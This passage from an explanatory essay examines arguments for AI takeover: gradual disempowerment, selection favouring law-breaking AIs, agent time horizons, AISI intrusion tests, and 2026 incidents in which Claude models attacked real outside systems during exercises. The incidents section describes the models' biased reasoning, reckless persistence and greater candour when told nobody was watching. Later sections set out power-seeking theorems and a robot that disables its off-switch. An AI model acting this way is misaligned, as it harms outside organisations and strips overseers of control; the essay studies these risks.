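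Carlsmith had offered a more important reply a year before Grace's post. He argued that corporations depend on human abilities and values in ways that a fully non-human corporation would not. Suppose a chief executive ordered a factory to poison a city's water. Chemists, drivers and managers would have to go along with it. Many would have families who drank the water, and any of them could refuse or call the police.

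Grace anticipates this reply and says that the argument must then mention such differences. She is right, because premise 2 treats a company of people and a company of machines alike. But once the argument mentions the difference, her objection supports a new worry. If companies stay under control partly because they need human staff, companies that replace their staff with AI lose part of what restrains them. Even with human staff, the restraint is imperfect, as the tobacco industry showed through decades of lobbying and advertising.

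### Competition without a plan

Companies could remove this restraint even if nobody wanted to lose control. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how this might happen. At first, a company's staff check everything an AI produces. After months without finding a mistake, they stop checking to save money. Later, the company gives the AI vague goals, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to make these changes fall behind their competitors.

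Suppose a job takes a person 100 hours, ten of them spent approving decisions, and an AI can do any part of it 90 times as fast. A company that keeps human approval finishes in 11 hours, while a rival that drops it finishes in just over one. As AI gets faster, human approval takes up a larger share of the remaining time, and companies have a stronger incentive to remove it. But Grace points out that employers cannot easily verify an AI's values, so they may prefer people where trust is important, even if the people perform somewhat worse.

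Hendrycks also argues that competition will change what AIs are like. Natural selection can happen without genes, as long as individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, since companies adapt them to different jobs, build new versions from old ones and copy the most successful. He expects this to favour selfish AIs, by which he means AIs that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. For example, an AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it.

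He cites the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average of a trait. If every copy inherits the trait exactly, the equation is

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / average w

where z is the trait, w is the number of successors an agent leaves, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more successors. Suppose half of all AI agents strictly obey the law (z = 0) and half break it when that pays (z = 1). If a law-abiding agent leaves 1 successor on average and a law-breaking agent leaves 1.2, the covariance is 0.05 and the average w is 1.1. The law-breakers' share rises from 50 to 54.5 per cent in one round, and to 86 per cent after ten. If regulators catch and withdraw a fifth of the law-breaking successors each round, each law-breaker leaves only 0.96, and their share falls.

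Narayanan and Kapoor claim that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, which would make this covariance negative for dangerous traits. That is plausible when customers see the harm, as they would if a self-driving car crashed, but much less plausible when the harm falls on strangers or appears years later. So both views could be right about different industries, and regulation could determine which is right about the rest.

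### Losing influence bit by bit

Hendrycks's scenario includes AIs that deceive people and seek power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humans could lose control even if every AI did what its users asked. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people. Voters and customers steer these systems deliberately, but this dependence protects people even when they aren't trying to steer anything.

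Most people have money to spend because they can do useful work. Wages make up about 60 per cent of US national output, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Farmers grow coffee and ships carry it because ordinary people can pay for it. If AI did most of the work, much less money would go to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what workers want.

Kulveit and colleagues identify pressures towards replacing people with AI. Companies can copy an AI in moments but need years to train a person. Employers face taxes and safety rules when they hire people but few equivalents when they use AI. And if students and companies expect AI to take over a skill, they stop investing in that skill, which makes AI more likely to take it over.

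People might lose power and still live comfortably. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer but decide less and less. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials until some people cannot afford necessities.

Culture has so far depended on human minds to spread. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AIs that write, select and pass on ideas could weaken this limit. A small example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these posts and articles became training data for later models. Models from other companies can now easily slip into the same character. However, Sydney did little harm and spread largely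 because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that ideas can spread without human interest.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator depends on police officers who could refuse an order. AI could supply revenue, surveillance and administration, so governments would have less reason to fear or please their citizens. Elections might continue while officials relied on AI to draft and interpret laws too complex for people to check.

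Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' taxes. Such states tend to be less responsive to their people. This is their best evidence because it comes from real governments, but the outcome is not inevitable. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive if they predate the oil money.

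These systems might not correct each other. For example, a government could tax AI companies and give the money to people who had lost their wages, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their profits to influence laws and public opinion.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while companies and armies still needed people for many tasks, people would keep much of their influence. History also gives some reason to doubt these scenarios, since by Kulveit and colleagues' own account, labour's share of US output has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century despite enormous changes in technology. They answer that earlier machines replaced particular tasks and left people free to move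 to others, whereas AI may be able to do nearly all mental work.

### Who owns the machines

Ownership is a strong protection against losing control to AI. Grace points out that AIs will probably receive no wages and that people will own them, so the earnings from their work will go to people. In the previous section's growth model, a party that keeps too little of its earnings never catches up.

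Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, explains that legal systems give companies legal personality mainly for practical reasons, such as accountability. They can also grant it for moral reasons, such as an entity's worth or autonomy. He concludes that neither kind of reason is yet strong enough to justify legal personality for AI. But an AI might not need to be a legal person itself. Gervais and Nay (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and interspecific law*, argue that the law could recognise companies that AI leads without human direction. Such a company might build up wealth that no human managed.

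People who own nothing also gain little from the fact that other people are the owners. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and workers receive 60. AI raises output to 300 but cuts the workers' share to 10 per cent, so they receive 30. A 20 per cent tax on the other 270 units would raise 54 and bring the workers' total to 84, more than they had before. Society could easily afford this, but the workers would then depend on a political decision for most of their income, and striking would no longer give them much leverage.

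Owners can lose control too. In the sense used here, control requires a strategy that works whatever the others do. An owner may have the legal right to switch off a company's AIs but be unable to use that right, because nobody else could run the company and competitors would take its customers within days. A child who inherits a business run by trustees is in a similar position, but can expect to grow up and understand the business.

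### How much work people have already delegated

Delegation has gone furthest in software. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, some companies now write very little code by hand, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has written about 90 per cent of its own code. The essay also gives a first-hand account of business briefs written entirely by AI, and expresses little doubt that major businesses now discuss decisions with AI and possibly defer to it.

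The remark about decisions is only an impression, and the amount of code is a poor measure of its value. An AI company is also likely to adopt AI sooner than a hospital or a court. But programming is skilled work, and the figure for Claude Code suggests that a company can have AI write most of a product's code and still sell the product.

People who delegate work can still control it. Engineers who no longer write code can still decide what a program should do, test it and reject it. A speechwriter can write every word of a politician's speeches without deciding any policy, as long as the politician reads them and can find another writer. But checking the work gets harder as the output grows. If AI produced ten times as much code and engineers spent the same number of hours reviewing it, each line would get about a tenth of the review time.

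Kulveit and colleagues suggest better measures of lost influence, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. A company could have AI write all its code and still score zero on both. Its people would give up far more control if they wrote the code themselves but let an AI choose the company's products, staff and investments.

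## Whether AI systems act on their own and would seek control

A machine could be more intelligent than all of humanity and still do nothing until someone asked it a question. The smartest doer argument therefore depends on whether AI systems carry out plans on their own, and whether those plans would include gaining control. Researchers can now measure fairly well how far AI systems carry out plans on their own, but they disagree much more about whether such systems would seek control.

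### How long a task AI agents can finish

The best-known measure comes from METR, a research group that tests AI models. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that METR expects the model to complete half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve of the form

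chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a human needs, h is the horizon, and k measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If k is 1, the tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time are only a quarter as long as its horizon.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it, and agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. "Half the time" is an average across tasks, and a model succeeds more reliably on some than on others. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

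The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow tenfold in a year.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can reflect different gains in ability, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

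METR's tasks also have clear instructions and an automatic check for success, which most jobs lack. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures on real work inside OpenAI, taken from its *Research acceleration* (2026), and inside Google. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's agents finish 46 per cent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, but fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models.

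Gaining control of anything important would be more like the messy work than METR's tasks, because other people would react and nobody would supply a test to show whether each step had worked. So the 27-hour figure probably overstates how far a present-day agent could get with such a plan. But an agent that can work towards a clear goal for the equivalent of three human working days is more than a tool for answering questions.

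### Breaking into networks

Computer security is one field where AI agents have recently become very capable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as well secured, with no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title broke into it without human help in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

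The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Still, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks. The models are clearly agents if judged by how they respond to obstacles, but people had chosen their target.

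### What the 2026 incidents show about motive

AI models have also broken into real systems that nobody had meant them to attack. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents, involving four different Claude models. In all four, the models were doing security exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them. They worked alone for 10 to 34 hours per run and got into systems belonging to outside organisations.

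Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, treated the incidents known at the time mostly as failures of the setup, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic no longer took those statements at face value and blamed two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The other was recklessness, a readiness to cause harm in order to finish a task.

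The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Researchers reran the model from points partway through the incident, varying the evidence that its surroundings were real. When the evidence was stronger, the model acknowledged more possible harm but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to judge that the systems were real, which suggests that being in the middle of the task distorted the model's judgement.

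The other models behaved differently. An internal research model stopped as soon as it concluded its target was real, but carried on in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the exercise allowed this. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between agents and no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. In some cases, the models tried to end the exercise, which a system driven to keep running or gain power would be unlikely to do. Anthropic was judging its own products, although it has given METR wide access for an independent investigation. Less reassuringly, when researchers questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, it was more willing to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

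Later models are not consistently safer. In a simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer Claude models did so about 30 per cent of the time. But AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

The incidents are evidence of misplaced persistence, and they give little support to the idea that AI systems already want control. They also show that a system can do serious damage without wanting it. At one point, Mythos 5 looked for money, but only because it needed to pay for a step in its plan to finish an exercise.

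### Intelligence and the will to dominate

Many critics think that fear of AI takeover confuses intelligence with the human desire to dominate. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Steven Pinker, one of the psychologists behind the cognitive niche theory, defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to an end and argues that the end comes from somewhere else. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes. He argues that humans have both intelligence and a desire to dominate because natural selection, a competitive process, produced them, and that no law makes all intelligent agents seek conquest.

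In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an article in *Scientific American*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun trace the human desire for dominance to our evolution as social animals. High rank brought our ancestors food, mates and safety, so wanting to dominate helped them leave descendants. Intelligence was one tool for gaining rank, as horns are for other animals, and does not itself create the wish to dominate. AI systems did not evolve this way, so Zador and LeCun see no reason to expect the wish in them unless people put it there.

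The objection works against the rebellious machines of films. It also weakens any argument that compares AI to human conquerors, because conquerors had very human ambitions. It has less force against the gorilla comparison, because few people who harm gorillas want to dominate them. Farmers who clear forest for land and miners who dig there for metal destroy the gorillas' homes, though they may never think about gorillas.

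The best-known defenders of the argument agree with Pinker that intelligence and goals are separate. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. His other main thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would still have reason to seek some of the same means.

### Why a coffee robot might disable its switch

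Russell gave a simple example in an online debate with LeCun and Zador that followed their article. With some invented numbers, it runs as follows:

1. A robot has a single goal, which is to deliver a cup of coffee.
2. It predicts a 5 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way.
3. A robot that is off delivers no coffee, so if it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is 95 per cent.
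4. It could disable the switch first. This takes a little time and leaves a 1 per cent chance of failure, so its chance of success would be 99 per cent.
5. It takes the action with the better chance, and disables the switch.

A coffee-delivery robot would have a reason to stay on if it understood that it cannot deliver coffee while it is off. It would not need a fear of death or a survival instinct. The same reasoning applies to money, which would let it buy more beans, and to a second robot, which could take over if the first broke down.

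The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out this reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that, unless its designers took precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources, because all of these would help it win more games. Bostrom listed similar means: survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He claimed only that these are useful for a wide range of goals and situations.

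LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine such a goal without building in safeguards. In the example, the designer could easily add a penalty equivalent to 10 percentage points for disabling the switch. Disabling it would then score 89 instead of 99, so the robot would do better to leave it alone and score 95. But the robot might then lock the kitchen door so that nobody could reach the switch, and the designer would have to penalise that too. LeCun's reply is strong if designers can anticipate the important cases or give the machine a general respect for human decisions, but weak if they have to list every forbidden trick, since a more intelligent machine can find more tricks than they can.

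### What the power-seeking theorem proves

For years, this reasoning rested on examples. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at a major conference in 2021, gave it a mathematical form. The paper uses a standard model of decisions in which an agent moves between states, chooses an action in each, and receives a reward that depends on the state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible over time. Power here is roughly an agent's average ability to achieve a range of possible goals from its current state.

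*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) analyses a small example in which an agent can either enter a shutdown state and stay there forever, or go to any of three other states where it can also stay forever. To maximise its average reward over unlimited time, the agent should go to whichever of the four states has the highest reward. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four states. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of them and another state does in the other 18, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in three-quarters of cases.

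An agent with *n* alternatives to shutdown should avoid shutdown in n/(n + 1) of cases, which is 90 per cent if there are nine alternatives. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice in the video game Pac-Man.

A swap shows that the share of reward assignments that favour staying on is at least half. If an assignment makes shutdown the best choice, exchanging the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the other states makes staying on the best choice. Every assignment that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on, and some assignments favour staying on both before and after the swap.

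The swap works only if the environment has the right symmetry. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) states that the futures one action leaves open must contain a copy of the futures the other leaves open. Staying on usually meets this condition when the alternative is a permanent shutdown, because an agent that stays on can also remain in one state forever. The theorem does not apply when neither set of futures contains a copy of the other.

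The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its environment perfectly and always makes the best choice. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, treats such an agent as a reasonable stand-in for a highly intelligent one. A more serious limitation is that the result covers only most possible reward functions, counted by treating every shuffling of the rewards alike. Engineers do not choose goals that way, and they could choose one of the few that favour shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) says the theorems describe "generic tendencies across goal-space, not facts about any fixed agent".

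Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. Turner and Tadepalli extended the result to many agents that do not choose perfectly, as long as changing a setting can redirect them from one goal to another. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár argued in 2023 that a trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. In their model, many different goals fit the agent's training equally well, and most of those goals are easier to achieve by staying on. But *The Veto Variable* notes Turner's warning that trained systems do not necessarily try to maximise their reward. Rewards during training strengthen some habits and weaken others, so a system can end up with habits instead of a single goal.

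### How far instrumental convergence goes

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's thesis on an imaginary superintelligent agent with random desires. If the agent makes one choice and each act leads to a different outcome, every act is equally likely to be the best one, so an act that gains resources is no more likely than one that gives them away.

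Gallow found three biases in rational agents with random desires. They tend to prefer acts that leave less to chance, since a coin toss between two outcomes can never be better than the better of the two. They also tend to keep their present desires and to prefer acts that leave more choices open. For example, if one door leads to a single outcome and another to a choice of two others, the second door is best for two-thirds of random rankings. He found no general bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that his results give at best weak support for expecting catastrophe.

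Defenders can reply that real agents make many decisions in a row, and that having money, energy and computers usually leaves more choices open later. In that case, a bias towards keeping choices open would often become a bias towards acquiring resources. This is plausible, but it does not follow from rationality alone, because it also depends on facts about the world, such as what resources cost and who will object if an agent takes them.

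Another philosopher, David Thorstad, accepts that many agents may find power useful, but points out that to threaten humanity they would have to seek so much power that getting it would permanently disempower people. Most people would find more money useful, yet few rob banks. A Pac-Man that avoids ghosts keeps its options open without taking over anything. The largest gap between the theorems and premise 5 is that the theorems give agents a reason to keep their options open, but don't establish how many options an agent would take from others.

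### When a takeover would be worth its cost

Grace adds that a capable AI might never try to take control, because it could pursue goals without being a maximiser. A maximiser ranks all possible outcomes and always acts to bring about the best one it can. People often pursue goals without doing this. For example, someone who wants a tidy house might tidy it on Saturday, leave the cupboard for another day and go out.

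One reply is that a system's designers, or the system itself, would have reason to make its preferences consistent. If it would pay a little to swap A for B, B for C and C for A, it would lose money each time it completed the cycle. But consistent preferences can still be modest. A system could correct this inconsistency and still aim only to keep a house tidy.

Grace's other reason is that for most goals, taking over the world is not worth the trouble. Suppose that ordinary work gives an agent a result worth *V*, a successful takeover gives it *W*, and a failed attempt gives it nothing. The attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is greater than V/W. The values below are invented.

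| Goal | Ordinary work (V) | Successful takeover (W) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Raise a shop's sales by 10% this year** | 90% chance of reaching the goal | 100% | over 90% |
| **Cure a certain disease within ten years** | 40% | 80% | over 50% |
| **Make as many shoes as possible, without limit** | 10,000 shoes | 1 trillion shoes | over one in 100 million |

The calculation supports Grace in the shop example, where the goal is limited and ordinary work nearly achieves it. The shoemaker's goal is unlimited, so even very poor odds would justify an attempt to take control. The disease is the most awkward case because the goal is limited and benevolent, but ordinary work often fails to achieve it. Hard problems of this kind are among the main reasons people want superintelligence.

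A ceiling on an agent's goal is also less protective if the agent cares about being certain. Bostrom imagined a machine that has to make exactly a million paperclips. Even after making them, it could never be quite sure it had counted correctly, so it might keep using resources to check. An agent that stopped at 99 per cent certainty would avoid this problem.

A more capable agent is more likely to succeed at a takeover, but it can also achieve more through ordinary work, so it may have less to gain from taking over. This comparison leaves out any objection the agent might have to harming people. An agent that cared enough about them would not attempt a takeover even if it were very likely to succeed.

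### An intelligent system that is not a doer

One way to avoid the problem would be to build intelligence without agency. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues proposed this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have two parts. One would form theories that might explain the data it had seen, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Both would give probabilities instead of confident assertions. The system would have no goals in the world and would not carry plans from one question to the next.

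Such a system could help scientists choose experiments. It could also act as a guard for AI agents by estimating each proposed action's chance of causing serious harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high. A good guard would have to judge actions independently. In Anthropic's tests, some monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted the model's repeated claims about a simulation.

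Even an AI system that only makes predictions could cause trouble if its makers rewarded it for accuracy and its predictions affected the world. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can lead customers to withdraw their money, which can make the bank fail. A system trained on the results might learn to prefer self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this by training the system without rewards that depend on what happens after it answers.

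A greater difficulty is that people can turn such a system into an agent by having software act on its answers, as they already do with language models. A Scientist AI would therefore be safe only while its owners chose not to do this, and they would have strong reasons to do it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outcompete tool AIs commercially, because agents can act without waiting for a person and can learn more by choosing what to try next.

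So far the market has gone the way Gwern expected. According to Udinmwen, the AI researchers who use coding agents most heavily spend as much as $23,000 a day on them. AISI's test shows why customers might prefer agents to advisers. An adviser with the same knowledge as GPT-6.2 Astra would have needed a person to carry out its suggestions, probably for much longer than 15 hours. Non-agentic AI is still useful as a guard, but it would replace agents only if laws or agreements restrained companies that preferred to build agents.

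### The kind of doer the argument requires

For deliberate takeover to be a danger, an AI needs more than the ability to finish long tasks. It must have goals that extend well beyond its current task, and it must be unable to achieve much of what it wants through ordinary work. It must also understand that people could stop it, have no strong objection to overriding them, and have a good enough chance of success. An agent can meet these conditions without being a perfect maximiser or valuing control for its own sake.

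Present-day agents partly meet some of these conditions. The models in Anthropic's incidents pursued a goal for many hours and overrode other people's interests to do so, but the goal was limited to a single exercise. Companies that gave similar agents permanent responsibility for making a business grow would be giving them an open-ended goal. Agents could also end up in control without seeking it, if people kept handing them decisions because that was cheaper.

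Pinker, Gallow and Grace may all be right about most AI systems, but there could still be exceptions. If a company ran a million agents and one in ten thousand had goals that favoured a takeover, a hundred agents would have such goals. Whether those hundred could take over would depend on how well they could work together and whether the other 999,900 helped people stop them.

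## What indifference to humans would mean for humans

Premise 5 is that an agent in control shapes the world to its own goals, and that an indifferent agent gives no weight to human survival. Its best-known expression comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wrote in 2008 that the AI would neither hate nor love people, who are made of "atoms which it can use for something else".

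This sentence is weak if "atoms" is meant literally. All living humans together weigh about 400 million tonnes, and the Earth weighs roughly 15 trillion times as much. Human bodies are mostly oxygen, carbon and hydrogen, so a machine that wanted raw material would have little reason to start with people. The sentence is more persuasive if "atoms" stands for everything that keeps people alive, such as farmland, fresh water, breathable air and sunlight.

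### Hostility, indifference and care

Suppose an agent scores each outcome as G + wH. Here G measures how well its own goals are going, H measures how well humans are doing, and w is the weight it gives them. If sparing humans raises H by h and lowers G by c, the agent spares them when

wh > c

| Attitude | Weight (w) | When the agent spares humans | How humans treat other animals |
|---|---|---|---|
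| **Hostility** | below 0 | only if harming them would cost it enough | malaria mosquitoes |
| **Indifference** | 0 | only if they are useful to it | ants on a building site |
| **Slight care** | just above 0 | if it is cheap | most wild birds |
| **Strong care** | large | even at great cost | a family dog |

An indifferent agent would not necessarily kill anyone. If people were useful to it, sparing them would serve its goals, and it would keep them as a farmer keeps bees. But when w is zero, the agent would not spare them if doing so set back its goals even slightly. Whether premise 5 leads to disaster therefore depends mostly on how much sparing humans would set back an AI's goals and on whether the AI would really give humans no weight.

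### How an indifferent agent could kill people

An indifferent AI could harm people most directly by taking resources they need. An AI seeking more computing power would need more electricity, and land that now grows wheat could hold solar panels. If it took enough farmland, people would starve without anyone intending it.

Large projects also have side effects. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview, MIRI's president Nate Soares compares humans to ants that die when a skyscraper is built. On another podcast, The Great Simplification, he said in November 2025 that a transformed world would serve most objectives better, and that "most transformations of the world aren't survivable", because people can live only in a narrow range of conditions.

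An AI might make the Earth hotter without wanting to, through the waste heat from its machines. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If machines used a thousand times as much power as people do now and got it from nuclear fusion, their waste heat would add about a sixth to the heat that the planet has to radiate into space. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the Earth would need to become about 4 per cent hotter, measured from absolute zero, which is roughly 10 °C. If power use doubled every year, it would grow a thousandfold in about ten years.

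However, Soares's "most" refers to the number of possible transformations, just as the power-seeking theorems refer to the number of possible goals. An AI's makers would be trying to get a transformation that humans would survive.

The third mechanism is deliberate killing. People could switch an AI off, bomb its power stations or build a rival to it, so an agent with no ill will might still kill them to remove the threat. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, thinks that killing most humans might be the easiest way for an AI to win a conflict, especially if the AI is fairly weak. A very powerful AI could protect itself from people with almost no effort, so this danger would be greatest while humans could still fight back. The danger from heat and lost farmland, by contrast, would grow with the AI's power.

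### What happened to the gorillas

Gorillas have mostly suffered from the first two mechanisms. People have hunted them and cleared their forests for farmland. Snares that hunters set for antelope also catch gorillas, and visitors can infect them with respiratory diseases. Few people have killed gorillas because they saw them as a threat to humanity.

By the 1980s, only about 240 mountain gorillas remained in the Virunga Mountains, on the borders of Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to Mongabay's *Mountain gorilla census reveals further increase in numbers* (2019). Conservationists then began protecting individual gorilla families every day, which they call "extreme conservation". The Conversation's *We don't know how many mountain gorillas live in the wild* gives counts of 458 in 2010 and 604 in 2016. It attributes much of the growth to constant monitoring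 and to vets who remove snares and treat infections. Of the 604 gorillas, 418 belonged to groups that were used to people and could be followed daily by rangers.

The only other population lives in and around Uganda's Bwindi forest, where a 2018 survey found 459 gorillas. Virunga National Park's *Recent survey shows continued growth* adds the two figures for a world total of 1,063. Researchers began another Bwindi census in 2025 and have not published a final count, but a Ugandan wildlife official said at the end of September 2026 that preliminary data showed growth, according to Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026).

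Their close relatives, Grauer's gorillas, have done much worse. They live only in the eastern Congo, where war, mining and farming have destroyed much of their protection. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) reports that their population has fallen by about 60 per cent in roughly 20 years, to fewer than 7,000. In a few places where local communities manage the forest, numbers have stayed fairly stable.

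Differences in human behaviour explain most of the contrast between the recovering mountain gorillas and Grauer's gorillas, and differences in the gorillas' intelligence or ability to defend themselves do not. This fits premise 1 well. The recovery shows that a weaker species can do well when some members of the stronger one protect it, but it gives no reason to expect protection from agents who don't care. Senckenberg warns that the mountain gorillas' gains could quickly reverse if the protection stopped.

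Affection is only part of the reason for that protection. Tourists pay to see gorillas, and people who live near the parks receive a share of the money. So the gorillas survive partly because they are profitable, although they never agreed to any exchange. Saving them also took only a small minority of humans, and most people have never spent anything on gorillas. A world with many different AIs might likewise include a few that protected humans, if the others let them, but a world under one AI that gave humans no weight would have none.

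### The price of Earth's sunlight

Some optimists think that a superintelligence would leave humans alone because space contains so much more than the Earth does. The Sun's output shows how little the Earth's share is. Sunlight spreads out evenly in all directions, so at the Earth's distance d it covers a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR². It therefore intercepts

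πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² = (6.4 million m / 300 billion m)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the Sun's output, or about one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose almost nothing.

In *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky replies that an AI would not spare Earth's sunlight just because it could easily do without it. Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's light as $77 is of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but he won't, because he has no interest in doing so. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that wanted to keep people alive would not need a large solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 billion watts, a tiny part of the sunlight that already reaches Earth. The size of space therefore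 matters much less than whether the AI cares about people.

Readers objected that Arnault does give money away. One put the total at about $100 million, more than a million times $77. Yudkowsky answered that people like Arnault give to causes they choose themselves, so their giving doesn't mean you would get $77. Gwern Branwen supported this point by imagining a far future in which humans are only one of countless earlier kinds of mind, all of which would like an Earth of their own. Another reader replied that humans would hold a special place as the species that started AI. That might matter to an AI that cared about its origins, but not to an indifferent one.

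This part of Yudkowsky's case is sound, but it applies only to an AI that seeks as much energy as it can get. One that needed only a few billion watts would have no reason to block the Sun. Yudkowsky expects commercial pressure to eliminate such systems. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, the company would call it a failure and build another. He is plausibly right about what companies want, but they can also make money from systems that work hard on limited tasks.

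A different weakness of the optimists' calculation is that it applies only to an agent that already has the rest of the Sun's output. Farming takes up nearly half of the planet's habitable land, so an AI confined to the Earth would give up a substantial part of its possible resources by leaving that land to people. The share it gave up by sparing the Earth would fall below a billionth only after it had expanded into space, and humans would have to survive until then. A patient AI could make that period safer by building in deserts and then in orbit.

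### Trade and the horses

Perhaps humans could support themselves by trading with the more intelligent agent. The economist David Ricardo showed in the nineteenth century that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
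|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Freedonia** | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| **Sylvania** | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

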